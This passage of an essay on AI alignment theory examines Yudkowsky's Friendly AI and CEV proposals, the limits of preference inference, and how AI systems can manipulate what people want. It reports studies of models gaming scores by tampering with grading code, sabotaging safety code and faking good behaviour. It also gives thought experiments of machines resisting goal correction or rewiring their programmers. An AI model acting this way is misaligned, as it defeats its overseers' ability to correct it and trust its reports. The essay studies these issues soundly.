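Loosemore is right that continuing would be incoherent if the machine's goal is to do whatever the programmers meant by happiness, because their protests show that the plan doesn't achieve that goal. But if the goal is a formula that scores dopamine, the protests show only that the programmers dislike the formula. The machine can admit that it often makes mistakes, recheck its reasoning, and correctly conclude that the drip gets the highest score. Loosemore did not show that every intelligent machine would have the first kind of goal, and the reply does not show that machines with the second kind are likely. It does show that builders have to make the machine care about what they meant, because intelligence alone won't.

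### What trained models do

Neither side had a capable machine to examine in 2014. Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's design than to a machine with a written supergoal, since their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training adjusts together. They also usually interpret vague requests sensibly. Asked how to make a sad friend smile, a current model will suggest a visit or a phone call rather than surgery. This counts against the idea that machines will follow spoken instructions as a literal-minded genie would.

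However, developers also shape these models by rewarding some outputs over others, and a reward can leave things out. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate its scores, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the imitations. As they optimised further, the imitation's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

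In one of their methods, the language model produces many answers and the reward model picks the best. They found that the true score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. Larger reward models generally gave better results. The damage was gradual, and the researchers could see the peak because they had the true score. Developers who want to satisfy real people have no such score to consult.

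More recent models have exploited faulty scoring in realistic work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. The rate was 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected the rates differed because o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. These answers don't prove what drove the behaviour, but they show that o3 could state the user's intention and still acted against it.

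Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The broader change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

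Later work made the effect stronger and easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley's team reported rates as high as 50% in some models when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026.

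These experimenters chose harmful training data on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case closer to an ordinary accident. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments that Anthropic had used for real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour. In one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

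Yudkowsky described a mind that lacks boredom but keeps all its other values. In these experiments, by contrast, training on one narrow fault changed many other behaviours at the same time. Loosemore's many weak constraints might protect a machine less than he hoped, because a single flaw in training can shift many of them together.

The same connections may make repair easier. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour in a model that had gone wrong this way. But they already knew the model was faulty, and it did not resist retraining.

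## Can the design find and correct its own mistakes?

The OpenAI researchers could repair their model because they knew it was faulty and it did not resist. The builders of a Friendly AI might not know that it was faulty, or it might resist repair. But correction was the point of Yudkowsky's design. He recalled in 2004 that once he took the problem of machine morality seriously, his first thought was that the programmers might not get it right on the first try. His 2001 design therefore has the machine question its goal, the programmers' reasons for choosing that goal, and the process they used to build it.

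### A goal that could be wrong

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a short dialogue. A programmer tells a young machine to love its mommy and daddy, meaning its programmers, and the machine decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. He protests and tries to change its goal. The machine refuses, because with a new goal it would be less likely to make the copies.

An obvious fix is to add a higher goal of keeping the programmer satisfied with the machine's goals. The machine then abandons the copies and prepares to rewire the programmer's brain, because rewiring would make him much more satisfied than he is now, while he is shouting at it.

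Yudkowsky's own remedy was external reference semantics, which treats the content of the supergoal as a hypothesis about something outside the machine. A machine that pursues whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness" can succeed by storing something easier there. If its goal is instead to make copies of the programmer, it won't cheat like that, but it won't accept correction either. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to aim at Friendliness itself and to believe, perhaps falsely, that Friendliness consists of making copies. Editing that belief would not bring about Friendliness, and a protest from the programmer would be useful evidence about what Friendliness is.

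His figures for an unnamed action show how much one protest could do. Applied to the copies, they describe 100,000 possible worlds, in 90,000 of which copying is Friendly. The programmer would object in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where it isn't, and in only 9 of the worlds where it is. Once he objects, the probability that copying is Friendly is

9 / (9 + 9,000) ≈ 0.1%

One sentence from the programmer overturns a belief the machine held with 90% confidence. If he says nothing, its confidence rises to about 95%, because he is more likely to speak up about bad plans than good ones. That inference is reasonable only if he knows about the plan, since a programmer who hasn't noticed it will also be silent.

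The machine also has a reason to ask before it acts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it consults the programmers and a 50% chance if it guesses. These odds are the same whichever answer is right, so the machine can value the programmers' advice before it knows what they will say. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a later, related idea, in which a machine serves a goal that someone has written down and locked in an envelope.

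Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough. If certain events raise or lower those probabilities, and the machine has no concept of anything beyond the events, it may simply pursue the events. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a related problem, in which a machine that is still learning its values also acts on its current values, and this can motivate it to manipulate the learning. Armstrong also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. External reference semantics avoids it only if the machine treats what the programmer tells it as evidence, because a machine that treats his approval as the goal has a motive to extract approval from him.

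The machine needs some reason to trust its programmers, and at first its main reason is that they told it they were reliable. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but thought it harmless if the claim was true. However, if the machine reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded, nothing they tell it can raise its confidence above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would do more damage, because people who lied about one thing may also have lied about the methods they gave the machine for detecting lies.

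### Why the programmer objected

If the machine learns only that copies are wrong, and not why, it may make a similar mistake by suggesting statues next. Shaper/anchor semantics was meant to let it learn why the programmer objected. A shaper is anything that produces or changes a person's goals, such as a belief that everyone counts equally or a habit of expecting reasons for exceptions. An anchor marks a goal whose causes the machine hasn't fully identified, as when the programmer objects to something but can't explain exactly why. The machine can then look for the missing reasons.

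In the running example, it might find that the programmer thinks other people matter as much as he does. That would rule out both a universe full of his statues and one full of copies of somebody else.

The machine could also correct mistakes the programmer doesn't know he has made. Suppose he adds that loving him means keeping him in bed when his back hurts, because he wrongly believes that rest will cure it. The machine can keep his concern for his health, replace the false belief, and conclude that it should get him walking, which is the opposite of what he asked for. This helps him more than obeying would if the machine has understood him, but a machine that is wrong about his reasons could overrule a good instruction in the same way.

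Shapers are the causes of the machine's goals, not goals themselves, so the machine is not supposed to satisfy them by altering the world. Rewiring the programmer's sense of fairness would therefore achieve nothing. Yudkowsky admitted that a badly arranged version might still manipulate people's moral beliefs to make its goals easier to satisfy.

He also hoped that studying reasons would make the result depend less on who the programmers were. People justifying themselves usually appeal to principles their listeners share, even when their decisions are selfish. If machines learned these principles and not just the decisions, two people who disagreed might produce machines that disagreed much less, or perhaps identical ones. He based this hope on his account of human psychology and had no results from machines to support it.

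Yudkowsky thought a young machine's guesses about shapers might be useless, because moral philosophy requires high intelligence. The machine may therefore be unable to correct its programmers' philosophy until it is very capable, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### "Frqendly"

Some mistakes lie in how the programmers built the machine, rather than in its goal or the reasons for that goal. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that plans to type "friendly" but produces "frqendly" because something inserts a stray q. Unless it has a specific reason to prefer the new word, it should delete the q and return to the plan. Causal validity semantics extends this to the machine itself. If a bug or a bad design made the machine differ from what the programmers intended, it should rewrite itself as they ought to have written it.

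In the dialogue, a machine with this ability reasons that its goal should come from what a sane version of the programmer wants, and that his latest statement is probably a better guide to this than his earlier one. It therefore accepts his correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

The ability to revise a goal is not much use without the habit of checking first. Yudkowsky's final version adds practice on earlier mistakes and rules of caution. The machine has been wrong before, and a ten-second delay does far less harm than accidentally obliterating the Midwest, so it asks the programmer whether he really meant copies. He says he didn't.

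In principle, causal validity semantics could correct the theory behind it. If the programmers came to regret giving the machine this ability, it should agree to let them remove it. But the theory depends on a rule that Yudkowsky considered flawed: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The machine's purpose comes from its programmers, whose values come partly from human evolution, which began with self-replicating chemicals that had no valid purpose to pass on. If the machine's purpose is valid, then somewhere in this history a cause without validity must have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids.

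He replied that if the machine applied the rule to everything, it would also lose any reason to apply the rule. He proposed that the machine judge each of its principles using all of them together, a process he called renormalization. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on part of this, and in 2004 he wrote that he had not come close to getting the theory right on his first try.

### The exits of 2004

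Yudkowsky looked for a more general way to correct mistakes. In CEV, the initial dynamic may replace itself, and it should shut down if people would not want it to run. He also wanted the rules to change now if people would predictably be horrified later.

He therefore rejected a starting procedure that gives everyone a separate wish. Separate wishes could not combine to rewrite the rules for how they affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, but he saw no way to do the reverse.

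CEV must also allow for failure. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the machine must leave the problem open rather than guess. It should then call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and thought that forcing an answer in that case would defeat the purpose of asking.

He originally proposed that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This rule would let our distant future selves warn us against some actions without giving them much power to direct what we do.

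Later in the same paper he changed his mind about where this rule belonged. A high bar for "yes" would protect people from bad changes but also make the programmers' first mistakes harder to correct. He decided that a strong enough majority might have to be able to rewrite the starting procedure completely, so he moved the rule to a list of ideas for the world that might come afterwards. The rule might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if it didn't get in the way of better ones.

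Two other checks involve people. A Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and either accept or refuse it. The programmers could also switch off the machine at any time before the final launch, but they could not adjust a running extrapolation to get a result they liked. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." (Whether a machine would leave its off switch alone is a separate problem.)

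Yudkowsky complained that he had not seen another proposal, "not even a casual guess", that allowed for people regretting the programmers' choices. This is a strong point against a fixed list of moral principles. It also applies to the moral emotions Waser wanted to build into machines, since a machine could not revise them if they were badly chosen. However, Waser intended his community of machines to provide a remedy from outside any single machine, so his plan does include some way to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky was also comparing his rivals' proposals with an aim of his own that he did not yet know how to program.

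### When the suspect is also the judge

Except for the human checks, every correction in CEV depends on the procedure that may need correcting. In Yudkowsky's potted plant example, the program that decodes the plant's leaves could also consult them about how to improve itself. If the decoder produced gibberish, the machine might detect the problem and shut down. But if it produced a clear request for more plants, nothing in the procedure would indicate a mistake.

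He did see that some questions would be circular, such as how people would define wisdom if they were already wiser by that same definition. They can instead ask how they would define it if they knew more, and then ask those wiser selves to define it again. Working in stages avoids the circle, but any errors the wiser selves can't recognise carry over from one stage to the next.

The procedure could still correct many mistakes. If it misjudges how much people value privacy but models their reactions well, it can predict their anger and revise its estimate. But if it systematically mistakes exhausted agreement for real agreement, its predictions of people's reactions will contain the same mistake, and repeating the check won't correct it.

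If different starting definitions of what humanity wants led to different final ones, each might be the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky didn't mind this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But meeting its own standard is no evidence that a result is good, and the results may disagree with each other. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, a discussion of an example by Armstrong, pointed out that the order in which someone learns things could affect the outcome. "Knew more" does not specify that order, and a person might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories but less after hearing a hundred stories of cruelty.

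Another commenter imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to only a thousand endpoints, and took this as a sign that the process is flawed. That doesn't follow, since good reasoning often leads people with different opinions to the same answer. But it does mean that the outcome may depend on the procedure as well as on people's initial wishes.

The same uncertainty applies to machines that behave well before they reflect on their values. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* distinguishes a model that is friendly more often after training from one that would still have the intended values after long reflection. Showing that training made a model friendly more often does not show that it would keep those values once it reflected on them.

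### Stopping at self-approval

Armstrong generalized this worry in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. A process of moral reflection stops when the resulting morality needs no further change by its own standards. That doesn't show that the person who began the process would approve of the result, or that nothing valuable was lost along the way. A nasty CEV would also be coherent and, by its own standards, need no further extrapolation.

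*Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death* uses the example of a fairly altruistic person who keeps deciding to become more altruistic. He extends his concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, then to objects, and eventually destroys all life. Several commenters replied that a more intelligent version of him would notice that the reasoning is bad. They may be right about this sequence, but they assume that greater intelligence preserves whatever makes the steps look absurd to us. Armstrong was asking what would preserve it.

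*Values determined by "stopping" properties* compares the drift to a game. In a slightly altered version, two players each start at 100 and take turns either keeping their number or lowering it. Each receives their final number in euros, and the player with the strictly lower number gets three euros more. Dropping to 99 would earn the first player 102 euros. The other player can then do better by dropping to 98, and this continues until one is at 0 and the other at 1. Neither can then gain by going lower, and the rules don't let them go back up. Each step improved the payoff of the player who took it, but they finish with three euros and one euro instead of a hundred each.

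Armstrong also argued that errors make a process more likely to stop too early. For example, it is difficult to reconcile individual freedom with the preservation of cultures. Dropping one of these values makes the problem much easier, and a mind that has stopped caring about freedom has little reason to start again.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a mind divides ten points of concern equally between the two values, and each round of reflection moves one point at random from one value to the other. A value that reaches zero never returns. Starting with k points out of N, the average number of rounds before one value disappears is

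k(N − k) = 5 × 5 = 25

Given enough rounds, the mind always loses one of its two values, after which it is perfectly consistent and stops changing. The model is pessimistic because nothing in it restores the balance between the values. If sound reasoning corrects most slips, both values could survive for a very long time. Armstrong's argument is therefore most worrying for a process whose errors build up faster than it corrects them, and he gave no estimate of how likely that is for CEV.

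One of his remedies was to penalise the process for moving too far from its starting point. Kaj Sotala objected that distant values need not be bad. He wouldn't mind if his descendants had no interest in literature or democracy, as long as they were happy and suffered little. The discussion then turned to measuring distance by what present values would lose. If U stands for those values and V for possible new ones, the distance is

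d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

where E_U(U) is how well U expects to do if a machine maximises U, and E_V(U) is how well it expects to do if the machine maximises V. This answers much of Sotala's objection, because a change that costs U nothing no longer counts as distant. But U is still the judge. If U belongs to a committed racist, a future without racism will be a long way off, and the penalty will discourage the machine from going there.

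### The Last Judge

The 2004 design's best answer to Armstrong's argument is a human judge, who could catch errors that the procedure lets through. But Yudkowsky was reluctant to rely on one because he thought any good future was certain to include something that would horrify people today. A judge from the America of 1800, for example, might have refused a better world because its acceptance of interracial marriage appalled him.

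He imagined a Last Judge who sees weeping parents whose infants have grown into something other than humans. The Judge reads wise-sounding philosophical justifications for this change and has to decide whether to shut down the machine.

To see how useful such a judge might be, suppose that 10 out of 100 possible outcomes are bad, and that the judge refuses nine of these but also refuses half of the 90 good ones out of shock. It then approves 45 good outcomes and one bad one, so the share of bad outcomes falls from 10% overall to about 2% among approved outcomes. However, most of the outcomes it refuses are good (45 of 54).

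These figures assume that the judge can see what is wrong. But the judge relies on the machine to describe the future, and a machine that is wrong about human wishes may also be wrong about which facts people would want to know. Suppose the judge recognises only one of the ten bad outcomes and still refuses half the good ones. The approved outcomes would be 45 good and nine bad, so about 17% of them would be bad, compared with 10% if nobody had judged them. The judge has still prevented one disaster, but an approved outcome is now more likely to be bad than an unjudged one.

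The judge therefore adds a second layer of protection only to the extent that the machine's errors don't affect the judge's view. A bad outcome goes ahead only if the procedure and the judge both fail, but the judge's mistake alone can prevent a good one. Yudkowsky wrote that refusing would leave humanity no worse off than before, but he also believed that other people might soon build a much more dangerous machine. If so, a wrong refusal could be disastrous too.

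Trying again after a refusal brings its own risk. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers about three attempts, because trying many definitions until one gave an attractive answer would be a way of steering. There is also a statistical reason for a limit. If every attempt is bad and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that one gets through in three attempts is

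1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Yudkowsky had not decided whether a Last Judge was necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until it had visibly outperformed the people who would rely on it, and he wanted to see the machine check a Friendly AI better than its programmers could. The programmers could test the machine on errors they already understood, but success on those tests would not show that it could find an error that neither they nor the machine had thought of.

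### Which errors would get through?

The safeguards have a good chance of catching an error if it leaves at least one person or machine able to recognize it. The 2001 machine could correct a programmer's mistake or false belief if it understood the programmer's reasons and asked before acting. A machine running CEV could report that people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate if it measured the chaos correctly. A Last Judge could refuse an obviously terrible future if the machine described it honestly and in enough detail.

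The judge might also reject an outcome that follows from a selfish majority's wishes. Yudkowsky conceded that 80% of humanity might vote to deprive the rest of any say, but he refused to prohibit this in the design because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. The procedure would be working as designed in this case, so its own checks would detect no error to correct.

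None of these safeguards would reliably catch a flaw in how the machine recognises agreement or approval if the flawed result was coherent and looked attractive to the judge. Yudkowsky also expected the programmers to give up their special role after making the final decision to launch. From then on, even people who saw the mistake would depend on the machine to treat their protests as a reason to change.

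## Can a machine work out what one person really wants?

Before a machine can combine everyone's wishes, it has to find out what one person wants. Yudkowsky imagined that it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain, which is far more evidence than any friend or psychologist has. But what people do fits many accounts of what they want, so the machine needs some way to choose between them.

### The apple at breakfast

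Suppose a woman eats an apple every morning. Presumably she likes apples. The explanation that she hates apples and always does the opposite of what she wants is silly, but it predicts her breakfasts just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a theorem. They model a person with a reward function R, which scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. All her good sense and mistakes are in the planner. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation. A pair of p and R fits her if p(R) = π.

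They assume that the machine already knows π, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. Even so, every possible reward function fits her, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Some of the pairs that fit are:

| What she wants | How she plans | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| R, an ordinary mixture of health, pleasure and so on | p, fairly sensible, with human biases | This is the account most people would give |
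| −R, the exact opposite | −p, which treats every goal as its opposite | The two reversals cancel out |
| Nothing (every action scores zero) | Produces π whatever the goal is | The goal makes no difference |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly rational | Each of her actions has the top score |
| To avoid exactly what she does | Perfectly irrational | Each of her actions has the bottom score |

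A helpful machine would buy her apples if it believed the first row and hide them if it believed the second.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Applying p to R in any pair that fits gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The last three rows are about as simple as π, since each adds only a few instructions to it. The second row differs from the first by two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

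They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible account in the first row is more complex than the silly ones, partly because it has to record exactly how biased she is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need to include details like this. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could contrive one in which the sensible account is the shortest. But even if the sensible account were simple, its exact opposite would be about equally simple in any ordinary language.

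### What would settle it

People guess each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose an option more often the more they value it:

probability of choosing c ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the value of option c to the person, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. She will choose tea about 73% of the time if β is 1 and she values tea one unit more than coffee, but also if β is −1 and she values coffee one unit more. Researchers can therefore infer only β multiplied by the difference in value from her choices. The formula gives the right answer because they assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. This assumption is very reasonable,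 but no record of her choices could establish it.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, while many human mistakes are systematic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions that such methods may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after long thought and would have a reason to reject the planner that gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubts about similar ideas, partly because those ideas seem to assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. Even if the suggestion works, it is consistent with the theorem, because it adds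 an assumption about people.

Looking inside the person's head may help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that is almost certain to win, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. If her brain estimates her chance of winning from the cards and she calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If her brain estimates the chance from Bob's manner and she calls when it is below 50%, she wants to flatter him.

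This favours a machine that can read brains. But it still has to decide which pattern of activity in Alice's brain is an estimate of her chance of winning, and that takes some interpretation too.

So the theorem is a problem mainly for a machine that starts with no assumptions about people. A machine that has learned from human writing is in a better position, because people often write about each other's motives, though it would still have to assume that what they write is mostly right.

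### A lie that saves a life

Suppose the machine does know what Fred wants and believes today. It then has to predict what he would want if he knew more.

Fred believes that lying is always wrong. He also believes that he must do whatever it takes to save an innocent life, and he has never noticed that these beliefs could conflict. Then he learns that a killer is looking for his neighbour and that only a lie will save her. If he gives up the first belief, his volition is to lie, but if he gives up the second, his volition is not to lie, and she dies. He can see the contradiction now that he knows more, but what he has learned doesn't determine which belief he should drop.

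The machine could predict which belief Fred would keep, but one of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that this may depend on the order in which he learns things. Fred will then adjust his other beliefs to fit the one he kept, so a small difference in what he read first could change much of what he believes.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reported something similar in experiments with a reasoning program. The program started with inconsistent beliefs and replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set close to the original existed. Goertzel gave no figures and noted that this was not exactly what CEV would do.

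For example, suppose Fred has decided that he may lie to save a life. He still thinks it wrong to lie to prevent injury, pain, embarrassment, or a minute's trouble. Each case resembles the next, so he finds it awkward to judge neighbouring cases differently. Let the awkwardness be 4 between life and injury, 3 between injury and pain, 2 between pain and embarrassment, and 1 between embarrassment and a minute's trouble.

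Fred starts with a total of 4. If he decides that he may also lie to prevent an injury, he removes 4 and adds 3, leaving 3. The next changes lower the total to 2, then 1, then 0. Each step makes him more consistent, but he ends up approving of lying to save someone a minute.

If Fred had reconsidered the first case instead, he could have gone from 4 to 0 in one step by deciding never to lie, even to save a life. That is much closer to where he started, but it isn't obviously better, because a machine that had to stay close to his present beliefs would let the neighbour die.

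### Fred and Susie

Goertzel also rewrote Yudkowsky's story about Fred's plan to murder Steve. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. Fred also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to outgrow lust. The machine looks into his mind and finds that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother. Without this attraction, the idea of marrying her would disgust him. By the reasoning Yudkowsky applied to the murder, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie.

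Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of a machine that treated him like this, and he expected most people to agree. Comparing the two stories suggests that readers accept the verdict about Steve partly because murder is wrong whatever Fred wants. Yudkowsky had tried to exclude that reason by asking only whether killing Steve would help Fred. The story about Susie excludes it better, since nobody needs protecting from the wedding. The reasoning looks much less convincing there.

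Yudkowsky's partial reply is that the machine should work out whether Fred would want a desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. Fred might disapprove of lust in general and still want to make his own decisions about marriage, mistakes included. The machine could then leave him alone even if it predicts that he will regret the wedding. Goertzel would presumably welcome this, because he thought that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. But the machine would have to know which mistakes Fred would want to be free to make, which may be as hard as the original question.

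Goertzel's other objection is that Fred could develop into many different people. The machine might average their wishes, but there are several ways to do that. Suppose six of ten possible future Freds would be mildly glad to have married Susie and score the marriage at +1, while the other four would bitterly regret it and score it at −3. A majority vote favours the marriage, but the mean score is −0.6, which is against it. Whether the machine concludes that Fred "really" wants to marry her depends on which method somebody chooses.

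### When the futures disagree

Bill Hibbard, whose proposal about smiling faces Yudkowsky had attacked, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that a prediction is a range of possible futures, each with a probability, and that there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. He was writing about humanity's volition, but the argument also applies to one person. He also found it hard to imagine the prediction converging, however powerful the machine, because the laws of physics are not settled. This reason seems weak, since Fred's feelings about Susie are unlikely to depend on undiscovered physics. Ordinary chance, such as whom he meets and what he reads, is enough to make his future uncertain.

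However, a person's wishes can be the same across different possible futures. Fred may end up in any of a hundred careers without ever wanting someone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Yudkowsky thought extrapolation could reduce uncertainty as well as increase it. In his example, someone can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

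When the predictions do diverge, CEV is meant to leave options open and wait for people to decide. This works well for choices that can wait. If Fred's future selves disagree about whether he should be a monk or a banker, the machine can leave both careers available. But it doesn't help with the neighbour, who will die if nobody lies for her, because waiting has the same result as deciding not to lie.

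The rule also works only if the machine detects the divergence. If it extrapolates Fred's volition only once, with him learning things in one order, it will get one clear answer and won't wait. It would have to repeat the extrapolation many times, varying the order in which he learns things, and compare the results. Nobody knows how much of Fred's volition would come out the same each time.

### Would a better-informed Fred know best?

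Philosophers debated this kind of idealisation before Yudkowsky wrote about it. Peter Railton defended it in 1986 in *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. On his view, what is good for someone is roughly what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead.

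The example is convincing, but Lonnie lacks only one fact. To know which whole life would be best for him, he would have to compare many lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one person could take them all in. Some lives depend on not knowing about the others. An Amish woman, for example, may live as she does without knowing what else she might have done. Someone who remembers being a film star and a soldier can't find out what her life is like by living it, because those memories would change the experience. That person could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why their judgement after such a strange experience would be reliable.

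Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the authority of the idealised person. How someone reacts to a fact depends on her character, so a timid person and a bold one can learn the same things about life at sea and react in opposite ways. Appreciating very different lives from the inside might require a person to change so much that she became, in effect, someone else. The actual person could then reasonably ask why that other person's opinion should decide what is good for her.

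A defender of CEV could reply that the machine would only have to predict Fred's reactions, without putting him through every life. This avoids the practical difficulty but not Sobel's deeper one, because if no single state of mind could appreciate all the lives fairly, there is no reaction to predict. Rosati's objection also becomes more serious the further the machine extrapolates. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to track this distance and be more cautious as it grew, which is sensible, but he didn't say at what point the extrapolated person's wishes would no longer count as Fred's.

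These objections do little to weaken the case for modest idealisation. Lonnie should have the clear liquids, and Fred should have box B. But Fred's informed opinion on how to design a world for everyone may be very different from his present one.

### When the machine changes the answer

So far the machine has only studied Fred. Once it starts to act, it can change what he wants, which may make him easier to satisfy.

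Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone for n rounds, the total is 10n. If it shows him conspiracy theories every round, the total is

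−100 + 100(n − 1)

Over two rounds, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it looks three or more rounds ahead, although he strongly opposed this at first.

Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes would not always solve this problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his wishes, it will work to keep him one. Following initial wishes can also give a person a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life. A system that followed his first ambition would keep pushing him to write.

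They compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every person Bob might become would find the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. In Bob's case, this prevents the system from acting.

CEV is an example of another of the eight objectives, which chooses one set of wishes as the correct one and judges everything by it. The advantage is that if the machine fixes its standard before it acts, it gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. Carroll and colleagues agree that nothing is wrong with this objective if the standard is good, but somebody has to choose the standard.

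To show why that choice can't be made from the scores alone, they tell another story with the same scores. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would object to what happened to Bob but approve of what happened to Diana, yet a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

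Yudkowsky's condition about being "more the people we wished we were" might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people directly score changes in their own wishes. Adding such scores would help, but it matters when the machine asks for them, because after his conversion Bob may be as pleased with the change as Diana is with hers.

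These invented examples prove that an objective can reward manipulation, but not that real systems often manipulate people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and claims that people partly form their preferences through their interactions with AI. If so, a high satisfaction score is ambiguous, because a system can earn it by respecting people or by shaping what they come to want.

### Are preferences the wrong place to start?

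Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. If a machine learns that Fred prefers one film to another but not that he finds it funnier, it will do badly at predicting what he would think of a play.

They also argue that some preferences don't exist. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good to her, a small bonus for moving, such as a slightly nicer flat, should tip the balance, but it may well not. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number. If the two numbers are equal, any improvement to one option gives it the higher number.

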